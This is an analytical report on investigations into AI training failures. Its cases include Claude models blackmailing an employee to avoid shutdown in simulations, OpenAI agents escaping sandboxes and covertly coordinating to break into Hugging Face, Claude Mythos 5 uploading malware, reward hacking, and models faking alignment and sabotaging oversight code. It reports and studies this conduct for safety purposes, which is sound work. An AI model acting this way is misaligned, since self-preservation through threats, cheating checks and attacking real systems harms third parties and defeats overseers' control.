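Anthropic has published an unusually detailed search for the cause of a training failure. In 2025, it tested models from several developers in invented dilemmas. In one, a model reads an organization's email and learns that the employee who is about to shut the model down is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of tests. *Agentic misalignment* reports that these were controlled simulations with fictional people, and that Anthropic had seen no such behavior in real use.

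Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe three explanations that Anthropic considered plausible for the Claude 4 models:

- Something in the training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was accidentally rewarding this behavior.
- The behavior was a bad side effect of other training, such as training for coding and other capabilities.
- Safety training had gaps, so in these situations Claude fell back on habits from pretraining.

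They now think that the third is "largely responsible". At the time, nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, and almost none had a model using software tools on its own. That had been enough for models that mostly chatted. They argue that in the tests, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved the way it had learned to expect an AI to behave in such a story.

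In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training seems to have tied good behavior partly to the character called Claude, though the model still misbehaved fairly often under that name.

Most of the other evidence comes from attempts to fix the failures. The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, keeping only responses in which the model had refused the unethical option. The average rate of misbehavior on three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 percent. The researchers then generated responses to such scenarios under a system prompt that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed the prompt before training. In these responses, the model explained its refusals in terms of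 values, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3 percent. Nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1 percent.

A very different dataset matched that result with only 3 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process), about 1/28 as many. In its conversations, the *user* faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so Claude is not acting on its own or under threat. Claude drafted and revised the dataset's prompts and answers in several steps, and the researchers removed two of the steps, one at a time. Without the step that rewrote the prompts, the rate of misbehavior was 2 percent, which is within the margin of error. Without the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave), the rate was 19 percent, close to the original 22.

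A third kind of repair changed what the model had learned before its conversational training. The researchers fine-tuned it on synthetic documents that discussed the constitution, mixed with fictional stories about admirable AI systems. None of this material was about the test scenarios, but the blackmail rate dropped from 65 to 19 percent. The 65 percent rate is higher than the 22 percent above because it measures blackmail alone and comes from a different starting model.

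### What the successful repairs prove

A repair is weak evidence about what caused a failure, because it can outweigh the cause without removing it. The tutoring company could fix its chatbot by adding a third signal that gives 0.2 to every reply that corrects a mistake. Correction would then score 0.9 and praise 0.8. But before March, the tutor corrected wrong sums perfectly well without this signal, so its absence doesn't explain the change.

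Several different repairs worked for Claude, and they can't all have reversed the same cause. Even if a faulty reward had been pushing the model toward blackmail, large amounts of good advice and uplifting fiction might have overcome it. The experiments show that better data can prevent the behavior, but not whether the original training lacked a good influence or contained a bad one that the new data outweighed.

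The repairs also fit poorly with one part of the verdict, that safety training lacked examples of models acting on their own. If that was the problem, very similar examples should have helped most. The filtered scenarios were such examples and barely worked, whereas the advice data, which was all conversation, worked extremely well. In a further experiment, Anthropic added tool descriptions to its safety training for reinforcement learning, although the model never needed the tools. The model then improved faster, by a small but significant amount. Safety training may have lacked reasons and variety more than autonomous tasks.

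Kutasov and colleagues also argued against the first two explanations by reasoning that if post-training had been the source of the trouble, it should have made the models worse. They took four versions of a smaller Claude model, three trained on the new documents and one not, and continued training them with reinforcement learning. The better-behaved versions kept their advantage, and even the version without the documents improved. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research that combines the first two explanations into one about misaligned rewards, adds that the improvement in a scaled-down run was slight and stopped early.

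That is fair evidence against the first explanation, at least for the smaller model. It is only weak evidence about the second, because the run used only training environments aimed at harmlessness, which the researchers chose as the most likely to reduce misbehavior. The run left out the environments that train coding and other capabilities, so it can't rule them out as a cause. Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic handles behavior problems by forming a hypothesis about the root cause and then testing it, for instance by training with and without a suspect environment. They report no such comparison for Claude 4's capability training.

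Research outside Anthropic gives some support to the idea of a pretraining habit. Tice and colleagues found that pretraining text about AI can change how a model expects an AI to act, and that the effect survives post-training. Frightening stories seem to be only part of the explanation, since the model pretrained on hardly any discussion of AI still chose the harmful action 31 percent of the time. However, their models answered multiple-choice questions and were far too small to run an email account.

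If Anthropic's explanation is right, the blackmail would not have happened without at least two causes: the pretrained model's tendency to act like a villain in a story, and safety training that covered conversation but not the kind of situation in which the blackmail occurred. Mackie's account allows an absence to be a cause, like the missing sprinkler in his house fire, but only as part of a set that includes something capable of producing the effect.

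Fixing one of the two causes can end the visible problem while leaving the other cause in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained directly on scenarios like the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the broader methods. Dubiński and colleagues deliberately produced a similar result by training models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could pass the standard tests, but they still misbehaved when a prompt contained hints of code. A developer who ran only the standard tests would have concluded that the later data had removed the cause.

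To measure how the habit and the gap combine, Anthropic would need four models: one with the new documents, one with better safety data, one with both, and one with neither. Its four versions of the smaller model came close to this. One had neither, one had the documents alone, and two had the documents plus a different kind of improved conversational data. Kutasov and colleagues write that the benefits of their methods add to one another, but without a model that had only the improved data, this experiment can't show whether that data helps as much when the pretraining habit is still intact.

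## What did the inquiries into the 2026 agent break-ins find?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into real organizations' computer systems, whereas Claude's blackmail had taken place in simulations, against fictional people. The models that broke in were working as agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands and reading the results, and in each case the task was part of a test of hacking skill. Both companies then searched the models' training for the origin of the behavior.

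OpenAI's incident involved Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but many found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. An unreleased research model did most of this, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

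### OpenAI's four patterns

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published with a longer technical report, OpenAI identified four patterns of misbehavior that contributed to the incident. To find out whether training had encouraged them, staff reviewed millions of training and testing runs, including the agents' written reasoning (their chain of thought).

| Pattern | In July | Evidence from training |
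|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Agents looked for ways to pass without solving their tasks | Complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and some of it earned rewards |
| Persistence on seemingly impossible tasks | Agents rarely gave up and took greater risks as they went on | Single cases of agents that kept trying when a task was accidentally impossible, but no rates |
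| Unauthorized communication | Agents with different tasks pooled their findings | The overall rate stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply |
| Goals adopted from other agents | Agents put aside their own tasks or objections when others gave instructions | None reported |

The evidence is strongest for reward hacking. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Agents were especially likely to probe their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but its training runs are too large for it to ensure that every task has a proper solution.

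A rise during training is weaker evidence than a comparison between two training runs. Models become more capable during training, and a more capable agent may find more loopholes even if it is never rewarded for looking for them. OpenAI didn't report retraining the model without the faulty tasks, and wrote only that the reinforcement "may have contributed".

OpenAI believes that the unauthorized communication grew out of legitimate training that has agents work together through a special tool and rewards cooperation. In rare cases, agents without the tool improvised their own channel, and training then reinforced this. The explanation is plausible, but the company reported no test of it, such as training a model without the tool.

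The figures on persistence come from the evaluation itself. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. If OpenAI counted each task once, agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

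These two factors may have had an effect only in combination. An agent with a solvable task has a reason to stop once it has solved it, however large its budget, while one with an impossible task and a small budget uses up its budget before it gets far. OpenAI did not give participation figures broken down by both difficulty and budget, which would show whether this is right.

The evidence that agents adopted goals from other agents consists of what they wrote during the incident. One reasoned that it should not harm an outside company's systems and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorization and continued. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part.

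In the technical report, OpenAI attributes the misbehavior to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": the impossible tasks, the models' persistence over long periods and the messages that drew other agents away from their goals. The combination may have been rare, but its parts had appeared during training in May, when agents left one another notes and reached the internet without permission, and one used somebody else's exposed credentials to search Hugging Face for a missing file.

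The events of early July also show that the break-in did not depend on the original security flaw. After agents had taken over the internal service that hosted their message board, OpenAI closed the route they had used and rebuilt the service, which wiped the board. It restarted the cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and by the end of July 8 agents had a new board and a new way onto the internet through a different flaw. The original board may still have had a lasting effect, because the research model had trained during the weeks when agents were using it. Willison had guessed in early August, before OpenAI published its report, that the key to understanding these events was that they began during training.

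OpenAI also identified causes outside the models' training. It had run the tests without the system prompts, software and monitors used in its products. When it later tested models with the production prompt and software, their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. Its monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if they had been running. Staff had also noticed the message board in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance. Any of these safeguards might have protected Hugging Face, but their absence doesn't explain why the models were inclined to attack it.

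### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI invited two independent AI safety research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

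The investigators agreed with OpenAI that impossible tasks were the usual starting point, but they described the motive more precisely. OpenAI had called attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver". According to METR, the agents had worked out the answers within hours but held back from using them because they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

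The belief was false. The agents had read the public paper and code for ExploitGym, but OpenAI's own version of the scorer lacked that check. OpenAI acknowledges that in many cases this reasoning kept agents attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right answer. If they had known the answer was enough, many would presumably have submitted it and stopped. They would still have cheated, so the mistaken belief did not cause the cheating, but it seems to have been necessary for much of the attack. The belief is not one of OpenAI's four patterns.

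METR's evidence also supports the claim that agents took on one another's goals. One agent coordinated much of the work and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 runs the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced to that agent.

The investigators could not check what OpenAI wrote about training. The earlier incidents during training were outside their remit, and they didn't see OpenAI's report before it was published. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access that the US agency that investigates transport accidents has. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR itself wants outside experts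 to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. Both would be necessary to test OpenAI's explanation.

Some commentators changed their explanation as details emerged. In *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face*, Küsters first called the incident a textbook example of reward hacking. After OpenAI presented technical details in early August, Küsters argued in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that reward hacking did not fully explain the incident, because a collective of model instances had shared their discoveries. OpenAI's list later that month included this point.

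The newsletter EHO Musings calls the incident a system failure and focuses on what OpenAI's engineers had built rather than on the agents' conduct. It lists impossible objectives, no way to exit a task by failing, an unlimited reasoning budget, powerful tools, a scorer that seemed worth gaming, shared infrastructure, and no rule that recognizing an unsolvable task counts as success. This is a useful correction because engineers could change each of these before the next run, while terms like "reward hacking" and "unauthorized communication" partly describe the misbehavior that needs explaining.

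In July, Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better infrastructure and safeguards would not be enough as models became more capable. He added that developers had to fix the training pipeline, and that nobody knew how.

### An open connection and what Claude did with it

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents involving seven runs by four Claude models. In every case, the prompt told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error in a test environment built by the same outside partner had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of programming packages, and 15 systems installed it.

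When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on July 30, it described them as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took these statements at face value. In September, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based on them. It now saw two kinds of misalignment, or departure from what the developer intends. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

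Anthropic changed its mind partly because of experiments in which researchers edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw and restarted it from chosen points in the record of its break-in. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, stronger signs of a real target should have stopped it. Those signs made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same tool outputs without the preceding events were also much more likely to recognize that the outputs came from a real system.

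The same configuration error exposed a different failure of judgment in Claude Opus 4.7. The model recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

Anthropic calls the error the "proximate cause" and believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But the error does not explain the models' conduct, because models faced with the same situation behaved differently. At key decision points in Mythos 5's record, Mythos 5 declined to take the next harmful step about 23 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always declined. In the record of an unreleased Anthropic model's break-in,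 however, Opus 5 almost never held back.

In another incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access during its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. This harm also required an internet connection, but the access was not the result of a configuration error.

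The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the Anthropic incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. That reasonably explains how the models reached outside systems, since one partner had built all the tests, but not why they attacked those systems.

### The search through Mythos 5's training

Anthropic focused on where the biased reasoning came from. It created 12 scenarios likely to provoke such reasoning, ran each model through every scenario five times, and had another model grade the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The table compares the average grades with results from two other simulated tests.

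| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased reasoning, average grade | about 4.6 | about 4 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Runs with a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | 39% | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Runs with an attempt to leave the test environment | 35% | 59% | 15% | 0% |

Mythos 5 reasoned no worse than Opus 4.8 by this measure, yet it took severely harmful actions about twice as often. Biased reasoning may partly explain Mythos 5's conduct, but it can't by itself explain why the two models differ. The percentages are probably higher than an ordinary test would give, because the automated tester tried to provoke bad behavior.

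Anthropic next looked for biased reasoning in the records of reinforcement learning. It found only milder forms, such as a model deciding that a shortcut was fine because the tests wouldn't check for it. Such reasoning appeared in 3.4 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes early on, 1.7 percent midway and 2.0 percent late. The share also stayed level or fell in the other models. Anthropic concluded that its training environments did not directly reward the behavior.

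Anthropic also searched for the excuse that Mythos 5 had used in the break-in, that its environment was simulated. The model used this excuse to justify reckless or dishonest actions in about 0.025 percent of its training episodes. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. The training environments really were simulated, and Anthropic suspects that training in so many simulations may bias a model toward assuming it is in one. Mythos 5 used the excuse unusually often early in training, but by the end its rate on such tasks was 0.14 percent, compared with 0.21 percent for the better-behaved Opus 5.

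Training could still be a cause even if the rate stayed level, because some environments may have rewarded the behavior while others held it in check. OpenAI says one reward signal had held GPT-4o's sycophancy in check.

Anthropic had left out some training that might have curbed this behavior. It had a few early "alignment environments", including ordinary tasks altered so that they were impossible, where the model was rewarded only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had seen between otherwise similar runs. Employees also found it much more usable, and weak evidence suggested that the environments made the model lazy, so Anthropic released that version.

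The comparison was confounded because the second version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary clarifying questions, which might itself have taught the model to press on when it should have stopped. Anthropic later ran a better experiment, in which it took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with a larger and more varied set of alignment environments. The average grade for biased reasoning was 5.2 at the starting point, 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the new version.

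This is good evidence that more alignment training would have reduced the biased reasoning. It is less direct evidence about the decision Anthropic regrets, because the environments it had left out were fewer and earlier than those in the later experiment. Anthropic says the omission "likely did contribute" to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment, but that it "could not identify a single root cause" and does not fully understand why the problem was so severe in this model.

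Later Claude models have improved further. In November, Anthropic tested how often six models misused off-limits resources in deliberately weakened environments. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Mythos 5 did so in 25.8 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7 percent, and the Claude 5.5 series and Mythos 5.2 in between 0.6 and 1.6 percent. Too much else changed between these models to tell from the improvement which part of Mythos 5's training was at fault.

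An outside investigation by METR might help. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR access to its employees and to transcripts beyond the dates of the incidents, for an initial eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents yet. Its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on the risk report. A November study of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research is also separate from the hacking investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

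### Planting a suspected cause

Developers can also test a suspected cause by adding it to a model that behaves well and seeing whether the failure appears. Dubiński and colleagues did this when they trained models on insecure code. Anthropic used the same approach to study the attack on Hugging Face, using a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking.

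It placed the variant in a simplified simulation of OpenAI's incident. The task had no honest solution, and the model was told that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count. The model could also find notes from other agents about attacking a simulated Hugging Face. The variant attacked in 38 percent of runs (error range roughly 26 to 52 percent). Eight production models, including the ordinary Opus 4.8, never attacked.

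The production models faced the same impossible task and could find the same notes, so those conditions were not enough by themselves. With the reward-hacking training added, they were enough at least some of the time. In Mackie's terms, the training was a necessary part of a sufficient set. The experiment doesn't show which other parts were necessary. Testing that would take runs with a solvable task and runs without the notes.

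Deliberately introducing a cause can show that it *can* produce a failure, but the original failure may have had another source. Anthropic deliberately encouraged its variant to cheat during training, whereas OpenAI's faulty tasks unintentionally taught its research model to cheat, perhaps to a much smaller degree. OpenAI found that cheating increased during training, which makes the same cause plausible for its model. A more direct test would be to retrain that model without the tasks that rewarded cheating, then rerun the evaluation in a sealed copy of the original environment.

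The experiment is less informative about Mythos 5. In the simulated hacking exercise, the model took severely harmful actions in 82 percent of runs but never attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Its misconduct may have a different cause, or the same cause may be too weak to produce this attack. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some of its models try to leave their test environments more often than others, but it has not confirmed this.

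## Does the phrase "root cause" fit failures that come from combined pressures?

Anthropic reported that it could not identify a single root cause of Mythos 5's misconduct, but OpenAI wrote that it had found the root cause of the goblins. Some safety researchers have concluded from studying hospitals, aircraft and power stations that failures in complex systems don't have root causes, so they would say that neither company could have found one. Many professional failure investigators disagree, often because they use the phrase differently.

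### The case against root causes

In the short treatise *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Cook observes that hazardous systems have many layers of defense, such as backup equipment, procedures, and staff who notice when something is wrong. These layers stop most single faults, so a serious accident happens only when several small faults combine. Each fault is necessary, Cook writes, "but only the combination is sufficient". He concludes that calling one fault the root cause satisfies a social need for something to blame and doesn't reflect how the system failed.

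In *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient*, a 2012 post on the blog Kitchen Soap, the engineer John Allspaw applied the argument to the people who run large websites. He claims that complex systems have no root causes, and compares looking for the root cause of a failure to looking for the root cause of a success. He thinks engineers want a single cause so that they have a single bug to fix, and managers may want one so that they have somebody to punish.

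Readers tested the claim on the crash of Air France flight 447, which killed 228 people. One listed the events: the captain took a break, a speed sensor froze, the autopilot disconnected as designed, the pilots climbed without adding thrust, and the aircraft stalled while they held its nose up. Another replied that holding the nose up was the root cause, because a pilot with enough height can recover from a stall by diving. Allspaw answered that the pilots climbed for a reason, and that preventing similar accidents depends on finding it. A third reader objected to an argument they had often heard, that whatever would have prevented an outage must be its root cause. They said that finding one way to prevent a disaster does not show that it had only one cause.

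*Why incidents can't be monocausal*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, gives a reason to expect incidents to have several causes. Bugs, typing errors and bad data turn up constantly in any large organization. If any one of them could bring the system down, the organization would not have lasted long enough to have the incident.

This reasoning fits the release of a bad model better than the training that produced it. GPT-4o's flattery reached the public only because the offline tests, the A/B test and the testers' doubts all failed to stop it. Training has fewer such defenses. Dubiński and colleagues made GPT-4o misbehave in unrelated areas by mixing one kind of bad data into ordinary conversation. The failure still depended on what the model had learned earlier, but it didn't require several independent faults.

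The formula "each necessary, but only jointly sufficient" also fails for redundant causes, such as the three training changes with pushes of 0.6, any two of which were enough. An analogy from Surfing Complexity's *Root cause of failure, root cause of success* helps explain when this happens. A group of people keeps a boulder balanced on a hilltop, and if one person falters, the others compensate. Suppose there are five people and the boulder needs three. If they leave one at a time, the boulder falls when the third leaves, and each of the three departures was necessary. If four leave at once, no single departure was necessary, because the boulder would have fallen even if one of the four had stayed.

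Cook's formula therefore works best when faults accumulate one by one and the accident happens as soon as there are enough. A model update that combines several changes is more like four people leaving at once. Wright's legal test corrects the formula by requiring only that each cause be a necessary part of *some* set of causes sufficient for the outcome. Cook's objection to singling out one cause still holds under this test.

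Cook's more radical claim is that an identical accident is already very unlikely, because the pattern of hidden faults keeps changing. This is harder to accept. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a hospital where a cataract patient received the wrong lens. The hospital's inquiry found that two lenses had been in the operating room and that staff had failed to double-check. The hospital then wrote a protocol stressing the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens, and added training, better documentation and a poster. A year later, a different surgeon there chose and implanted the wrong lens. Similarly, after OpenAI closed its agents' first route to the internet, the agents soon found another. The second route used a different security flaw, but the agents were still inclined to look for one.

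Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, emphasizes interactions without giving up on deeper causes. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents can happen even when every component works as its designers intended, if nothing keeps the whole system within safe limits. She distinguishes three levels of causes:

- the events that directly lead to the loss, such as an explosion;
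- the conditions that produced those events, such as a badly designed valve or an operator who missed a warning;
- the systemic factors that allowed those conditions, such as complacency, production pressure and poor management of change.

Leveson expects correcting systemic factors to bring the broadest benefit because they contribute to many accidents, while events are usually unique to one. In GPT-4o's case, the flattering replies belong on the first level and the weakened reward signal on the second. The practice of combining separately tested changes without measuring their joint effect on sycophancy belongs on the third. This systemic factor is close to what the NRC and DOE mean by a root cause.

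### Several root causes, each worth repairing

Many people who use the phrase don't believe in single causes. Bill Wilson, who commented on Allspaw's post, was trained to expect two or three root causes, plus less important contributing causes, when he entered the nuclear power industry in about 1994. In his first big investigation, he found only one root cause. The vendor had focused its software tests so heavily on showing that a modification changed nothing else that it neglected to check whether the modification itself worked. The same gap had caused trouble several times in the previous couple of years. The vendor had expected him to blame human error.

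Wilson's finding illustrates how useful the repair sense of "root cause" can be. Closing the gap he found would have prevented several failures, including the one he was investigating, even though the gap didn't start a chain of events and would have done no harm if the programmers had made no mistakes.

*Exploring the Problem Space* (2023) argues against speaking of several root causes, because an outcome can have many contributing factors or a root cause, but not both. It relies on ASQ's definition, in which the root cause sets the entire reaction in motion. Two factors can't each do that, so the objection holds when "root cause" means the origin of a failure. It doesn't apply to Google's definition, which concerns repairs. Still, the word "root" suggests a single origin, and readers of a postmortem may not know which definition the company used. *The process and perspective of serious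 incident investigations*, a review covering community mental health services, reports that more than 80 percent of the literature it examined treats root cause analysis as the dominant approach. It also reports criticism that the phrase presumes a single cause and a linear chain, and that investigators in mental health services rarely find root causes.

Critics can accept the phrase "root cause" while an incident is still unexplained. Surfing Complexity's *Making peace with "root cause" during anomaly response* (2020) observes that an engineer who says during an outage that the root cause is still unknown only means that something is wrong and nobody understands it yet. An OpenAI employee could have said so on the weekend of the GPT-4o release without misleading colleagues. The phrase becomes a problem in the published explanation.

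Another objection to looking for points of repair is practical. Surfing Complexity's *Not causal chains, but interactions and adaptations* (2025) examines a guide from the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. The guide recognizes that accidents have many causes and rarely accepts operator error as the only one. But it compares root causes to the roots of weeds, which grow back if a gardener removes only the leaves. The post argues that a complex system contains many undiscovered faults. If components A and B interact badly and cause an outage, repairing them does nothing about D and E, whose interaction may be more likely to cause the next one. The repair may also create new problems. The post recommends studying how the system usually copes with its faults.

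For a chat model, that would mean asking why earlier updates had not produced so much flattery. OpenAI credited its primary reward signal, so it would be useful to know how much more pressure toward flattery that signal could have offset. In the invented example with pushes of 0.4, two changes leave a margin of 0.2 before the model flatters. A company that had measured this margin would have known that adding the third change, whichever it was, would be too much. Measuring the margin is still a repair that prevents recurrence, but it also protects against combinations that haven't happened yet.

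Peerally and colleagues report estimates that hospitals carry out 45 to 70 percent of recommended actions, and that investigators often settle for weak measures such as reminders. If nobody checks whether a repair worked, calling the problem it targeted a root cause is only a prediction. A defender of the phrase can accept this, since Google's definition requires only that the repair give engineers confidence.

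### Is every failure a case of Goodhart's law?

Many different failures may also share one deep cause. The most popular candidate is Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Developers can't directly score what people want from a chat model, so they score something that usually goes with it, such as approval or a passed test. Reinforcement learning then favors whatever raises the score, including flattery and cheating.

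A small flaw in the measure can matter a great deal if training pushes hard enough. Suppose a model flatters in 20 percent of its replies before training, and flattery earns 0.2 points more reward than candor. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, the model would flatter in 23 percent of its replies after gentle training ($\beta = 1$) and in 65 percent after training ten times as hard with the same flaw.

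The flawed measure can't be the whole explanation in this example either, since it was present in both runs and only one went badly wrong. Surfing Complexity's *The problem with a root cause is that it explains too much* (2024) makes the same objection about software. If a configuration system makes mistakes easy, people may call it the root cause of an outage, but engineers use it every day without an outage. Large systems are full of such vulnerabilities, and if each were a root cause by itself, the systems would be down all the time.

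OpenAI presumably used imperfect measures in all five major updates it made to GPT-4o in its first year. Goodhart's law may explain why the March version already tended to flatter users, but not why the late April version was so much worse, which depends on what changed between the two.

Goodhart's law also doesn't cover every training failure. When Dubiński and colleagues trained models to imitate insecure code, the problem came from the examples, not a misleading score. Kutasov and colleagues attributed Claude's blackmail largely to a gap in safety training rather than to a reward for bad behavior. A broader version of the law could cover these cases, for instance by counting any training data as an imperfect measure of what people want, but it would mean little more than that training went wrong.

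A general cause can still be worth knowing, because it affects how often failures happen and what form they take. Smoking explains much of a city's lung cancer, though not why one smoker fell ill and another didn't. Training that relies heavily on users' approval makes a faulty update more likely to flatter people than to insult them. Emmett Shear predicted that training on user feedback would lead to more such failures. His claim is about rates, so one successful update doesn't refute it.

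### One mechanism inside the model

Different failures could also share a mechanism inside the model. The best evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, the effect that Dubiński and colleagues produced with insecure code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions and answers. Each set covered one area, such as health, law, car maintenance or computer code, and contained either correct or incorrect answers. They asked the models 44 questions designed to reveal malicious or illegal advice. Every type of incorrect data made the model misaligned, and the correct versions did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

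To see what the training had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, few of which are active at once. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, chose 1,000 whose activity had risen strongly, and tested each by adding it to the activity of the original GPT-4o. Of the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly, the most powerful was one they called the "toxic persona", which responds most to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, while subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model in this comparison from the aligned ones.

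Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, including bad ones. Training on wrong answers strengthens the characters who would give them, so the model also picks up those characters' other behavior. The same seems to happen in reinforcement learning. When the researchers rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for incorrect answers, it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its reasoning.

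The mechanism was less uniform than this summary suggests. Models trained on obviously wrong advice were more likely to give absurd answers, and a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in them. Models trained on insecure code talked more about wanting control. No model's pattern of misbehavior matched the pattern produced by any single feature. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a second process besides the shift toward bad characters. The title suggests that this process is damage to the model's ability to play different characters, which the researchers tested by having models answer questionnaires in various roles.

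Failures that share a mechanism can still have different origins. All house fires involve rapid oxidation, but an investigator still has to find out whether a short circuit or an oil stove started a particular one. The toxic persona feature also exists in the normal GPT-4o, so its existence can't explain why one fine-tuned model failed and another didn't. The models differ in how active the feature is, which depends on the training data. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, 25 percent incorrect health advice was enough for mild misalignment, but insecure code had to make up 75 percent, even though the same feature was involved in both cases.

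*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) investigates where the features come from. The researchers found similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text connected with them. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic instruction-response pairs with the same content did. The effect therefore depended on the form of the training data as well as its content.

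Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025) looked for a link between cheating and wider misconduct in a more realistic setting. The researchers used synthetic documents or prompts to teach a pretrained model ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks that allowed the cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to reason about malicious goals, pretend to be aligned, and cooperate with malicious users. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 percent of the time.

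The researchers then changed the instructions so that the model understood cheating to be acceptable during training. It still cheated in more than 99 percent of cases, but its misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent. Reward hacking alone was therefore not enough to produce most of the misalignment. It also mattered that the model understood the cheating as forbidden. Wang and colleagues describe an OpenAI experiment in which reward hacking on real coding problems also increased deception and sabotage of oversight, but the model scored zero on their main test of misalignment. The effects of reward hacking can thus differ considerably depending on the model, the tasks and the tests.

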